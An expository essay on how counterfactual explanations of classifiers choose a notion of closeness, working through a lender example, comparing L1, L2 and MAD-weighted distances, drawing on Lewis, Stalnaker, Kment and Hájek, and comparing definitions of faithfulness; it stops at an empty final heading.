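# Closeness in counterfactual explanations: which notion of minimal change is faithful to the model

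## What a counterfactual explanation is and why it needs a distance

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a model's input that would have produced a specified different output. In the standard example, a bank's software refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, and the bank explains that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, used this case to propose counterfactuals as a general way of explaining automated decisions. They intended these explanations to help the applicant understand the decision, find grounds for contesting it, and learn what to change before applying again. None of these uses requires understanding the inner workings of the model, which in a neural network may involve millions of numbers.

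European law has since moved some way towards the idea. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian telephone operator had refused a customer a contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment, according to Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision*. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could be appropriate to tell such a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, and that handing over the algorithm alone would not be enough.

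A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as "accept" and "refuse", and its features are the quantities it takes as input. Suppose a lender's classifier has two features, income *a* and savings *b*, both in units of £10,000, and accepts anyone for whom 2*a* + *b* is at least 10. An applicant with *a* = 3 and *b* = 2 scores 8, so the lender refuses. On a graph of income and savings, the applicant is a point, and the line 2*a* + *b* = 10, called the decision boundary, separates the refusals from the acceptances. A counterfactual is a point on the other side of that boundary, even when there are hundreds of features and the boundary is a surface that nobody can draw.

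Most points on the other side of the decision boundary would make poor explanations. The lender would also have accepted this applicant with an income of £2 million, which is true but wouldn't help the applicant. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives a better reason for choosing the nearest point. Suppose gender makes no difference to the model, but an explanation takes the nearest accepted input and also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. The applicant would think gender was a cause of the refusal. Requiring the smallest change removes irrelevant changes like this, so Freiesleben defines a counterfactual as the shortest step that crosses a decision boundary, though several steps may tie.

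But "shortest" is undefined until someone chooses how to measure distance, and a pound of income, a pound of savings and a year in the same job have no built-in common scale.

### Prediction loss plus distance

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell borrowed the phrase "closest possible world" from the philosophy of counterfactuals and turned the search for it into an optimization problem. Training a model means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. To find a counterfactual they keep the weights *w* fixed and adjust the input instead:

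$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f_w(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the candidate, $f_w(x')$ the model's output on the candidate, and $y'$ the output the applicant wanted. The first term is a prediction loss, which is zero when $f_w(x')$ equals $y'$. The second is the distance from the original. The number $\lambda$ weights the loss against the distance. Maximizing over $\lambda$ rules out every candidate whose output differs from $y'$, because a large enough $\lambda$ makes the objective arbitrarily large for any such candidate. In practice, one solves for $x'$ with a modest $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$.

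The lender's rule is simple enough to work through by hand. Let the output be the score, the target 10, and the distance the sum of the changes in income and savings. With $\lambda$ = 1, the best candidate has an income of £38,750 and a score of 9.75, which is still a refusal. With $\lambda$ = 10, the income is £39,875 and the score is 9.975. As $\lambda$ grows, the income approaches £40,000 but never reaches it, so whoever uses the method has to check that the result is classified as an approval, or aim slightly past the boundary.

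Neural networks add a worse difficulty because the search can settle in a local minimum, a candidate that no small adjustment improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) states that as $\lambda$ grows without bound, the procedure tends to the closest input with the desired output, or at least to a local minimum of the loss. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, avoid this problem by writing both the model and the distance as logical formulae. A solver determines whether any counterfactual exists within a given radius, and repeatedly halving the range of possible radii approximates the smallest one, with a proof that no counterfactual lies nearer than a stated bound. The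 algorithm accepts whatever distance its user supplies, so it does not settle the choice of $d$.

For $d$ itself, Wachter and colleagues suggested what they called a sensible first choice, to refine for the subject and the task:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The sum of the numerators alone is the L1 or Manhattan distance, which is the total size of the changes. The L2 or Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. To compute a feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), one finds its median over the data, takes the absolute difference between each person's value and that median, and then takes the median of those differences.

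Suppose that five earlier applicants had incomes of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, in the lender's units. The median is 4, the gaps from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 5, and the MAD is 1. If their savings were 0, 1, 5, 9 and 40, the median is 5, the gaps are 5, 4, 0, 4 and 35, and the MAD is 4. If the richest applicant had £100,000 in the bank instead of £400,000, the MAD would still be 4. Wachter and colleagues preferred the MAD to the standard deviation because it is robust to outliers in this way. Dividing by the MAD means that a change of a given size counts for less in a feature that varies widely between people than in one that hardly varies.

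### One refusal, three explanations

The refused applicant needs to raise their score by two points. Below are the lengths of three changes that would do this, with the shortest under each distance in bold.

| Change | L1 | L2 | L1 divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by 1 (£10,000) | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Income up by 0.8 (£8,000) and savings up by 0.4 (£4,000) | 1.2 | **0.89** | 0.9 |
| Savings up by 2 (£20,000) | 2 | 2 | **0.5** |

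A different counterfactual is closest in each column. Under L1, a unit of distance raises the score by two points if it goes on income and one if it goes on savings, so the closest counterfactual changes only income. L2 squares the changes, so one large change adds more distance than two moderate ones, and the closest counterfactual splits the change between income and savings in proportion to their weights, two to one. When each change is divided by its feature's MAD (1 for income, 4 for savings), a unit of distance still raises the score by two points through income but by four through savings, so only savings changes. L1 distances typically concentrate the change in a few features, which was part of their appeal for Wachter and colleagues, because people find a change in one or two variables easier to grasp.

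L2's answer reproduces the model's own weights only because of the choice of units, so the match is not a reason to prefer L2. If we record savings in thousands of pounds and rewrite the rule so that it accepts exactly the same people, the nearest accepted input under L2 has an income £9,975 higher and savings about £50 higher. Plain L1 also depends on the units. Dividing by the MAD removes this dependence because the unit cancels out.

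MAD weighting makes the distance depend on the population. Increasing savings is the closest change in the last column only because the MAD of savings is more than twice that of income. A second lender with the same rule, but with customers whose savings vary less, would advise the same applicant to earn more. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) raise this objection in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, calling such scaling "somewhat arbitrary". They report that the literature had by then mostly converged on the MAD-weighted L1. Scaling by one lender's data might equate a year in the job with $5,000 of income, and scaling by a competitor's might equate it with $10,000, so the two lenders could explain the same refusal differently.

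Other ways of scaling by the data can be even more fragile. Karimi and colleagues divide each numerical feature by its range. For the five earlier applicants, the ranges are 7 for income and 40 for savings, and the L1 explanation is again "save more". If the applicant with the largest savings had £100,000 instead of £400,000, the savings range would shrink to 10 and the lender would tell this applicant to "earn more", even though its rule had not changed.

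Barocas and colleagues prefer to measure a change by how much money, effort or time it would take the person. This suits an applicant who wants advice, although these amounts differ from one person to the next and the lender seldom knows them. It is much less useful to an applicant who wants to know what counted against them, because a distance that favours whatever is easiest to change may conceal that the decision depended on something like race, which nobody can change.

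Wachter and colleagues had an argument for L1 beyond convenience. A person may use the explanation to look for mistakes in their file. If mistakes in different features are independent, and their sizes follow a Laplace distribution (sharply peaked at zero, with fairly heavy tails), then the nearest approved input under a suitably weighted L1 corresponds to the most likely mistake that would account for the refusal. For this to hold, the weights would have to reflect the typical size of an error in each feature, whereas the MAD measures how much people differ from one another.

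### Valid, sparse and plausible

Besides being close to the original input, a counterfactual must first of all be valid, meaning that the explained model gives the target output on it. The flip rate is the fraction of counterfactuals that are valid, measured over many inputs. All three changes in the table are valid.

A counterfactual is sparse if it changes few features, however large each change is. Sparsity is usually measured by counting the changed features, a measure called L0. In the lender's case, L0 rules out the mixed change but cannot distinguish between "earn £10,000 more", "save £20,000 more" and even "earn £1 million more", because each alters one feature.

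Plausibility is the degree to which a counterfactual input looks like real data of the target class. Most combinations of feature values never occur, so realistic inputs occupy only a small region of the input space, called the data manifold. A small change can easily move an input outside this region. *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) gives the example of a medical counterfactual in which the patient's height has to change by three metres. The risk is greater with images, where the same optimization often produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the model misclassifies them.

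The choice of distance strongly affects how plausible a counterfactual is, as an experiment by Wachter and colleagues showed in 2017. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. For each of five students, they then computed counterfactuals that would give an average predicted grade. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. Under the unscaled squared L2 distance, the counterfactual had an LSAT score of 20.6 and a grade-point average of 8.4, which no real student has. When each feature was scaled by its standard deviation, the grade-point average was 2.9 and the LSAT score 34.1. Under the MAD-weighted L1 distance, only the LSAT score changed, to 34.9.

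When the search was restricted to the two recorded values for race, the counterfactuals for both black students changed their race to white under all three distances. This is good evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not change their race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that a feature's absence from a counterfactual does not prove the feature irrelevant, because a counterfactual shows only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

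Researchers have not since settled on one measure. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) still reports closeness using the MAD-weighted L1 distance from 2017. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing methods of recourse (advice on how to obtain the other decision), uses L2 distance for closeness and measures plausibility by the average distance to the nearest training examples. The criteria can also favour different counterfactuals. In a toy example from *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), a person is 25 years old and earns €25,000. Sparsity favours the counterfactual that changes only their age, to 70. Euclidean distance on comparably scaled features favours the one in which they are 35 and earn €65,000.

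### Three true statements about one model

All three of the lender's explanations are true, because the model accepts the application once the changed figures are entered. Validity therefore cannot rank them, and plausibility ranks them by how income and savings go together among real applicants, which is not a fact about the rule. The explanations still leave quite different impressions. An applicant who hears only "save £20,000 more" will probably conclude that savings weigh heavily, although the rule gives a pound of income twice the weight of a pound of savings. One who hears only "earn £10,000 more" may conclude that savings do not count at all.

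One of these statements is more faithful than another if it better reflects how the model reaches its outputs. Wachter and colleagues (2017) did not try to establish which statements are faithful in this sense. They wanted to describe how a decision depends on external facts, without conveying the model's internal logic. People's reactions to the explanations can't settle the question either. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, points out that an explanation's faithfulness and its power to convince people need not go together. It adds that researchers usually lack a ground truth to compare explanations with, since that would require knowing the model's internal reasoning. In the lender example, anyone can read the whole rule, but the choice among the three explanations is still open.

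The candidate notions of closeness differ in what they measure. Distance in pixels or raw features compares the inputs number by number, as all the distances above do. Distance in the latent space of a generative model compares the compact coordinates that the model turns into data, in the hope that a small change in them turns one realistic input into another. Distance in the classifier's own representation treats two inputs as close when they produce similar activity inside the network being explained. Distance in human-readable attributes counts the changes a person could name, such as "smiling" or "has a watermark". Distance in a causal model of the inputs accounts for the influence of features on one another, such as a rise in income that may also raise savings.

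## Closeness between possible worlds and closeness between inputs

Wachter and colleagues borrowed the phrase "closest possible world" for their method from a theory about the meaning of sentences. Philosophers wanted to know what could make "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" true when nobody struck the match. Their answer uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. The sentence is true if its main clause (the consequent) holds in the worlds that make its if-clause (the antecedent) true and otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual world.

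Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 made this precise in slightly different ways. For Stalnaker, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in the world most similar to ours where A is true. Lewis doubted that there is always exactly one such world. In the version given in Lewis (1979), *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, the sentence is therefore true when some world with both A and C is more similar to ours, overall, than any world with A but not C. On both accounts, the sentence is trivially true if A is impossible.

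The lender's case shows why the restriction to close worlds matters. The refused applicant earns £30,000 and has savings of £20,000, and the lender accepts anyone whose savings plus twice their income come to at least £100,000. The lender would have accepted this applicant if they had earned £10,000 more, but would have refused them if they had earned £10,000 more and had no savings. If a counterfactual concerned every world in which its antecedent holds, these two claims would contradict each other. They are compatible because the applicant still has £20,000 in savings in the closest worlds where they earn £10,000 more.

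### A ranking needs no numbers

Both accounts require only a ranking of worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes $x \leq_w y$ for "x is at least as close to w as y is". Most theorists in this tradition require the relation to be transitive and to compare every pair of worlds, with ties allowed. Many add a condition called centering, which makes each world closer to itself than any other world is. In this notation, and leaving impossible antecedents aside, Lewis's truth condition reads:

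$$A > C \text{ is true at } w \iff \text{some } v \in A \cap C \text{ has } v <_w u \text{ for every } u \in A \setminus C$$

Nothing here specifies how much closer one world is than another, whereas a distance between inputs does. The distance also gives a ranking, in which $y$ is at least as close to $x$ as $z$ is whenever $d(x,y) \leq d(x,z)$. Different distances can give the same ranking, as L2 and its square do. In the search of Wachter and colleagues, the sizes of the distances still affect the result when $\lambda$ is finite, because the search trades distance off against prediction loss. With $\lambda$ = 1, the lender's best candidate under L1 had a score of 9.75. Doubling every distance lowers that score to 9.5, even though the ranking is unchanged. The difference between the two scores shrinks to zero as $\lambda$ grows, and in the limit only the ranking affects the result.

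A distance also has properties that similarity between worlds may lack. It is symmetric, whereas Lewis gives each world its own ranking of worlds by similarity. A distance that adds up differences also lets a large enough gain in similarity on one feature offset a loss on any other.

### Ties, and regions with no nearest point

Stalnaker's account relies on the uniqueness assumption, that no two A-worlds tie for closest. Lewis's counterexample, which Hájek retells in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), concerns the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. If they had been compatriots, would both have been French or both Italian? Nothing favours either answer, and Lewis's condition makes neither "they would both have been French" nor "they would both have been Italian" true.

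Several inputs are very often equally close to the original. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) apply the semantics of Stalnaker and Lewis to classifiers, using the Hamming distance (also called L0). One of their examples has three yes-or-no features, and the output is 1 if the first two are both on or if the third is on. If only the first feature is on, the output is 0, and switching on either the second or the third changes it to 1. Both changes involve one feature, so the closest-world explanation is a disjunction: if the second or the third had been on, the output would have been 1. A method that returns a single nearest input gives only one of these two alternatives.

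For the lender, the same procedure gives "had your income been at least £40,000, or had your savings been at least £40,000", with the other figure unchanged in each case. These two clauses cover infinitely many tied inputs, but Ignatiev and colleagues warn that with many features such a disjunction can become exponentially or even infinitely large.

Stalnaker's account also needs the limit assumption, that there are closest A-worlds rather than an endless series of closer and closer ones. Lewis's example was "if I were over 7 feet tall". A height of 7 feet and half an inch is closer to his actual height than 7 feet 1 inch, and 7 feet and a third of an inch is closer still, but there is no smallest height over 7 feet.

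A classifier that accepts an input when its score is above 0.5 is in the same position. Let $f$ be the score, a continuous function, let $x$ be the refused input and $x'$ any accepted one. Now move a small fraction $t$ of the way back from $x'$ towards $x$:

$$x_t = x' + t\,(x - x'), \qquad d(x, x_t) = (1-t)\,d(x, x')$$

Because $f$ is continuous and $f(x')$ exceeds 0.5, $f(x_t)$ also exceeds 0.5 when $t is small enough. So $x_t$ is an accepted input closer to $x$ than $x'$ is, and since $x'$ could have been any accepted input, no accepted input is nearest. The argument works for L1, L2 and the MAD-weighted L1. It fails for L0, which takes only whole-number values and so always has a minimum, usually shared by many inputs. If the classifier instead accepts scores of at least 0.5, the accepted region includes its boundary and a nearest accepted input exists.

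This matters little to a search that aims slightly past the boundary, but it is a bigger problem for Lewis's semantics. Suppose the lender requires more than £100,000 in total and only income can vary. On Lewis's condition, if the applicant had qualified, their income would have been below £40,001, below £40,000.10, and below any other figure above £40,000. Hájek argues that one may conjoin all these consequents, even infinitely many. No income that qualifies satisfies them all, so a possible antecedent leads to a contradiction. Hájek concludes that Lewis should have accepted the limit assumption, but that brings its own problem. If the lender instead requires at least £100,000, it comes out true that if the applicant had qualified, their income would have been exactly £40,000, which is a strangely specific consequence of so loose an antecedent.

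### Nixon and the button

Both accounts leave open what makes one world more similar to ours than another. In 1975 Kit Fine showed that the everyday notion of similarity gives wrong answers. Suppose President Nixon could have launched a nuclear attack by pressing a button. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world in which he presses it and some small fault stops the signal is much more like ours than a world in which the holocaust happens, so on the everyday notion the sentence is false.

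Lewis replied that the similarity behind counterfactuals need not be the similarity we judge offhand. He proposed starting from counterfactuals we already know to be true or false and looking for a similarity ranking of worlds that gives the same results. He assumed deterministic laws and a launch system in perfect order, and compared four worlds in which Nixon presses the button. A "miracle" in the table is an event that breaks the laws of the actual world.

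| World | Miracles | Match with actual history | Holocaust |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | One small one just before the press, such as a few extra neurons firing | Perfect until then, poor afterwards | Yes |
| $w_2$ | None | Imperfect at all times, even in the remote past | Left open |
| $w_3$ | A second small one stops the signal | Perfect until the press, close but imperfect afterwards | No |
| $w_4$ | A second, enormous one also removes every trace of the press | Perfect before the press and again soon afterwards | No |

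The sentence about the holocaust is true only if $w_1$ is the closest. For $w_1$ to beat $w_2$, a long stretch of perfect match must be worth a small miracle. For it to beat $w_4$, even perfect match for the whole future must not be worth a huge one. In $w_3$ there are fingerprints on the button, a click on the office tape and a depleted gin bottle, so the later match is only approximate, and it must not be worth even a small miracle. Lewis therefore ranked four considerations:

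1. Avoiding large, widespread and varied violations of the laws matters most.
2. Next comes making the region of perfect match in space and time as large as possible.
3. Then comes avoiding even small, local violations.
4. Approximate similarity of particular facts has "little or no importance", however much those facts concern us.

The fourth consideration is a problem for citing Lewis in support of an L2 distance between inputs, because L2 measures approximate similarity of particular facts. Suppose each world were described by a long list of measurements, and we added up the squared differences from the actual world. Nearly all the measurements in $w_3$ would be close to the actual ones, but hardly any in $w_1$ would be after the holocaust. L2 would therefore select $w_3$, which is the mistake Fine pointed out. An unweighted distance over pixels also gives every pixel some influence, whereas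 Lewis insists that some respects of comparison have no weight at all. In his example, the ratio of vowels to consonants contributes nothing to how similar Wittgenstein's writings are to Heidegger's.

An input has no laws of nature and no history, so the other considerations carry over only loosely. The nearest thing to perfect match is a feature that keeps its exact value. By that standard, the lender's L2 explanation (£8,000 more income and £4,000 more savings) does badly, since it changes both features to shorten the total distance. The two explanations that change one feature each do equally well, and only approximate similarity could separate them. Applied this way, Lewis's ranking supports something like the Hamming distance of Ignatiev and colleagues. But the Hamming distance depends on the form's layout. If the lender records annual and monthly income separately, a pay rise changes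 two entries, and extra savings become the closest change.

### Same facts, different explanations

Lewis was unsure whether approximate similarity should have little weight or none, and admitted he didn't know why different cases came out differently. Kment (2006), in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, offers a reason. Suppose someone has two machines that toss fair coins by a truly random process, uses one, and gets heads. It doesn't seem true that if they had used the other machine, it would also have given heads. Now suppose they offer you a bet on heads, you decline, and the coin lands heads. Your decision had no influence on the toss. Here "if you had accepted, you would have won" does seem true, which means that the coin would still have landed heads. The actual and counterfactual worlds could share the heads outcome in both cases, but sharing it makes them closer only in the case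 of the bet.

Kment explains the difference by the principle that a fact holding in two worlds adds to their closeness if and only if it has the same explanation in both. With the other machine, heads would have had a different cause. A lottery example shows how this principle conflicts with Lewis's second consideration. Inside a sealed box, a random process sends a signal to one of two devices, which then draws the winning ticket, and ticket 17 wins. We have no reason to think that 17 would still have won if the signal had gone to the other device. Yet a world in which the other device also drew 17 would match ours perfectly from then on everywhere outside the box. Perfect match over a vast region can therefore add nothing to closeness. Kment's evidence for these verdicts is intuition, backed by an informal poll of acquaintances, but the verdicts are hard to reject.

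Lewis wanted his ranking to explain why the future depends on the present while the past does not. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000), argues from the behaviour of irreversible physical processes that it fails to do so in many ordinary cases.

Hájek rejects the whole approach, and objects separately to "most" and to "similar". Any account that looks only at the *most* similar worlds, or at the top of any other ranking, ignores lower-ranked possibilities that had a real chance of happening. Suppose Hájek did not click his fingers last year. Lewis's second consideration favours the longest possible match with actual history, so it implies that if he had clicked them at some time last year, he would have done so at the stroke of midnight on New Year's Eve. To illustrate the objection to *similar*, imagine that you arrive a minute early for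 an appointment after a long journey. In the most similar world where you get lost, you get lost very briefly, so "if you had got lost, you would have arrived on time" comes out true, even if the most likely wrong turning would have delayed you by an hour.

On Hájek's replacement, a counterfactual with antecedent A and consequent C is true when the chance of C given A was 1 at a time shortly, but not too shortly, before A would have come about. By this standard, "If I had released the cup, it would have fallen" is false, because someone might have caught it. Hájek accepts that most of the counterfactuals we utter are false, although many are approximately true.

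### When the antecedent fixes the whole input

How much of this dispute carries over to a classifier depends on how much of the input the antecedent fixes. In the sentence "if the form had shown an income of £40,000 and savings of £20,000, the model would have accepted it", the antecedent fixes every feature, so anyone with access to the model can check the sentence by running the model on those figures. Similarity between worlds is then needed only to exclude worlds in which the lender had installed a different model or the computer malfunctioned. Barring such a malfunction, the chance of acceptance given those figures is 1, so the sentence meets even Hájek's standard.

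On this reading, the distance between inputs only determines which of many true statements the lender reports, not whether they are true. Lewis's fourth consideration is then no objection to L2, because Lewis was ranking worlds to settle which counterfactuals are true. For the same reason, his theory can't justify L2 or any other distance. A lender who reports the nearest accepted input needs some other reason to think it is the most informative one.

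White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, doubt that any single instance is informative enough. Drawing on the philosophy of science, they argue that a satisfactory explanation needs both counterfactual instances and a causal equation, or system of equations, that supports them. The lender's case partly supports their view. Someone who knows that the rule is a weighted sum, and learns that either £10,000 more income or £20,000 more savings would have been just enough, can work out the relative weights of the two features. Reporting both of the inputs that tie under L0 therefore reveals more about the mechanism than reporting only one.

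Ignatiev and colleagues define another kind of explanation that doesn't use distance at all. It lists which features to change and which must keep their values, and guarantees the new output whatever values the remaining features take. In their three-feature example, switching on the third feature guarantees an output of 1 regardless of the other two, and switching on the second guarantees it if the first stays on. Together, these two statements describe the model's whole rule. In tests on tree ensembles and neural networks, such explanations generally changed no more features than those from popular methods that return a single point.

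### When the antecedent fixes only part of it

Few explanations list every feature. Suppose a bank tells an applicant, "You would have got the loan if your income had been £40,000." Its software checked a complete input in which only income had changed, but the applicant hears a claim about a life in which they earned more. Whether that claim is true depends on what else would have been different in that life. The explanation leaves this out, so a notion of closeness has to determine it.

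Suppose this applicant could have reached £40,000 only by taking a course that cost £15,000 of their savings. If we hold the savings at £20,000, the lender accepts. If we subtract the cost of the course, the savings fall to £5,000, the total is £85,000, and the lender refuses. On the usual reading of counterfactuals, as Lewis describes it, the past stays as it was until shortly before the change. The extra income then arrives by a small miracle, such as an unexpected pay rise, and the sentence is true. But Lewis also grants that in some conversations it is natural to reason back to what must have led up to the change. Suppose Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel. Depending on the context, people accept either that Jack would refuse if Jim asked him for help today, or that there would have been no quarrel. Researchers on causal models have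 since formalized both kinds of reasoning, and von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2023) keep the term "small miracles" in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*.

On Kment's principle, whether keeping savings at £20,000 makes a world with a higher income closer depends on where the savings came from. If the applicant inherited them, the savings have the same explanation in that world, so keeping them fixed makes it closer. If the applicant saved the money from their salary, keeping the amount fixed may not make the world any closer. The lender's form records only the amounts of income and savings, so no distance computed from them can distinguish the two cases.

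Vague antecedents cause more trouble. For an applicant earning £30,000, "If your income had been higher, we would still have refused you" is true under any ordinary distance, because the closest higher income in whole pounds is £30,001, which is still too low. On Hájek's account, neither this sentence nor its opposite is true, since the rise might or might not have been large enough, and reporting a probability is more informative.

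Whether a counterfactual with a disjunctive antecedent is true can depend on the distance used. Consider "if you had earned £10,000 more or had no savings, we would have accepted you". Under L1, the higher income is closer (a distance of 1 against 2), so the sentence is true. Under the MAD-weighted L1, losing the savings is closer (0.5 against 1) and the lender refuses, so the sentence is false. Most people would call it false under either distance, because an applicant with no savings would have done worse. Hájek uses the same kind of case against every account that is based only on the closest worlds. His example is "if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy", which sounds false even to someone much more likely to go to Rome.

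### When the antecedent is the output

One can also reason from the output back to the input, as in "had we accepted you, your income would have been £40,000". Wachter and colleagues' optimization works in this direction, taking the desired output as given and searching for an input. The explanation the lender prints usually goes from input to output.

Closeness matters much more when the sentence is reversed. Under L1, an accepted applicant would have had an income of £40,000 and savings of £20,000. Under L2 the figures are £38,000 and £24,000, and under the MAD-weighted L1 they are £30,000 and £40,000. These reversed statements contradict one another, so at most one can be true, and which one depends on the distance. By contrast, the corresponding forward statements are all true.

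Lewis's usual way of understanding counterfactuals rules out all three. If it keeps the past fixed, it also keeps the completed form fixed, so a different output could only have come from a computer error. To get an answer about the input, we have to keep the model's rule and let the earlier facts vary, as in the quarrel between Jim and Jack. Lewis noticed that English speakers mark such reasoning with "would have to have been". The lender can safely say that the applicant would have to have had a higher income or larger savings, because that follows from the rule, but no exact figure does.

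An exact figure must therefore be justified by facts outside the rule, about how applicants come to have their incomes and savings or how errors get into forms. Wachter and colleagues offer this kind of justification when they argue that a suitably weighted L1 distance finds the most likely mistake in a person's file. If their assumptions about errors hold, this is a good reason to prefer one input over another. But it depends on the source of the data, and would be just as good if the lender replaced its model with one that accepted the same people for different reasons.

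### How philosophers have judged the borrowing

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, criticize researchers for relying on similarity between worlds without examining what the notion requires. Similarity is vague, and many orderings of worlds are possible, some of which give contradictory verdicts on the same sentence. They propose a table of ten kinds of assumption that designers should state, including what similarity means in the case at hand and whether the criteria of comparison are socially justified. However, their summary of Lewis's ranking lists approximate similarity of particular facts as something to secure, and omits his view that it has little or no importance. A reader who knows Lewis only from this summary would think that L2 distance had philosophical support.

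Most of Kasirzadeh and Smart's argument concerns social categories. In their example, a lender's algorithm refuses a mortgage to Nora, who is Latina and earns $40,000. Two possible explanations are "If Nora had earned $60,000, she would have received the loan" and "if Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan." They argue that the second assumes one could change Nora's race and leave everything else about her the same, which makes sense only if race is a detachable biological trait. They regard that view of race as scientifically outdated.

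This objection is strong against a sentence about Nora, whose antecedent fixes one fact about her life and lets closeness determine the rest, but it has less force against a sentence about the model. If the form has a box for ethnicity, one can change the entry, run the model again and see whether the output changes, without settling what race is. The counterfactuals that changed black law students' race to white in the 2017 experiment revealed something about the network in this way, but it would be a mistake to present that result as knowledge of how the students' lives would have gone.

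*Counterfactuals Without Worlds*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes a similar distinction and argues that many counterfactual explanations are under-specified rather than false. An input that changes a classifier's output answers a "syntactic question about a model", but people who offer it as an explanation, as advice or as grounds for a challenge also imply answers about what could have been different, why it would have mattered, and for whom. The paper identifies three defects: explanations omit the range of alternatives considered, hold fixed features that causally depend on the changed ones, and lose their connection to the person and the institution they are supposed to serve.

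The proposed cure is a "counterfactual contract", a statement with six entries that accompanies the explanation. For the refused loan, a lender might fill it in like this:

| Entry | A possible statement by the lender |
|---|---|
| Contrast | Acceptance of this application rather than refusal |
| Modal space (the alternatives considered) | Incomes and savings within reach of someone in the applicant's occupation |
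| Causal commitments | A pay rise would leave existing savings as they are |
| Admissible actions | Earning more or saving more, but not borrowing to inflate the balance |
| Stability of the decision rule | The lender will apply the same rule for the next six months |
| Answerability | The lender owes the applicant a fresh decision once the figures are met |

Such a contract would remove much of the trouble with partial antecedents. The applicant who would have had to pay for a course could see at once that the causal commitment is wrong in their case. The contract would help less with choosing among true explanations. A lender could complete all six entries and still be free to report either "earn £10,000 more" or "save £20,000 more", unless in its account of the alternatives it also ranked them by closeness and gave a reason for the ranking.

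## What it means for a counterfactual to be faithful to a model

A lender might justify reporting one true explanation over another by arguing that it is more faithful to the model. But researchers have used "faithful" for at least three properties of a counterfactual: it agrees with the data, it agrees with what the model has learned, or it changes the model's output.

*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) defines faithfulness as agreement with the data. A faithful counterfactual must not be a local outlier, and it must be connected to regions dense with observations that the classifier gets right. The paper gives the example of a 22-year-old without a college degree whose credit application has failed. One method suggests reducing credit card debt from $5,000 to $3,500 and raising savings from $200 to $600, which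 fits the data. Another suggests quadrupling a monthly income of $2,500 and cutting the number of loans held elsewhere from five to two, which is an outlier. This is a sensible standard for advice, but it hardly depends on how the classifier reaches its decisions.

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if it is consistent with what the model has learned about the data, even if the model has learned something wrong. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The network gave all three results a high probability of being a 7. One was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, one looked like an adversarial example, and only the third looked much like a 7. But the third method relied on a separate generative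 model, so the image's realism may reflect what that model learned more than what the classifier learned.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked language models to edit a text so that their own prediction would change. They defined faithfulness as the fraction of edits that succeeded, which is also called the flip rate.

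A simple example shows how the three definitions differ. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "smiling" whenever it detects a watermark, and ignores the face. In its training data, nearly all the photographs of smiling people have the watermark and hardly any others do. We want to explain the classifier's output for a photograph of a serious face without a watermark.

| Change to the photograph | Typical of real "smiling" photographs | Typical of "smiling" as the model has learned it | Flips the output |
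|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark added | No | Yes | Yes |
| Watermark and smile added | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smile added | No | No | No |
| Faint noise that barely triggers the watermark detector | No | No | Yes |

Adding only the watermark best shows how this classifier works, but none of the three definitions singles out that change. Agreement with the data favours adding a smile as well, because serious faces with watermarks are rare. Agreement with what the model has learned leaves the two changes tied, since a smile makes no difference to the model. The flip rate doesn't distinguish either of them from the noise. Closeness favours the watermark alone, because the smile is an extra change that the output doesn't depend on.

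*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) requires that the counterfactual be a realistic image, that its realistic neighbours also belong to the target class, and that the change point in the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. The paper measures alignment with that direction by a cosine, which is 1 for perfect alignment. This measure would favour adding only the watermark, but like L2 distance, it depends on the units of the features.

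### Faithful and convincing

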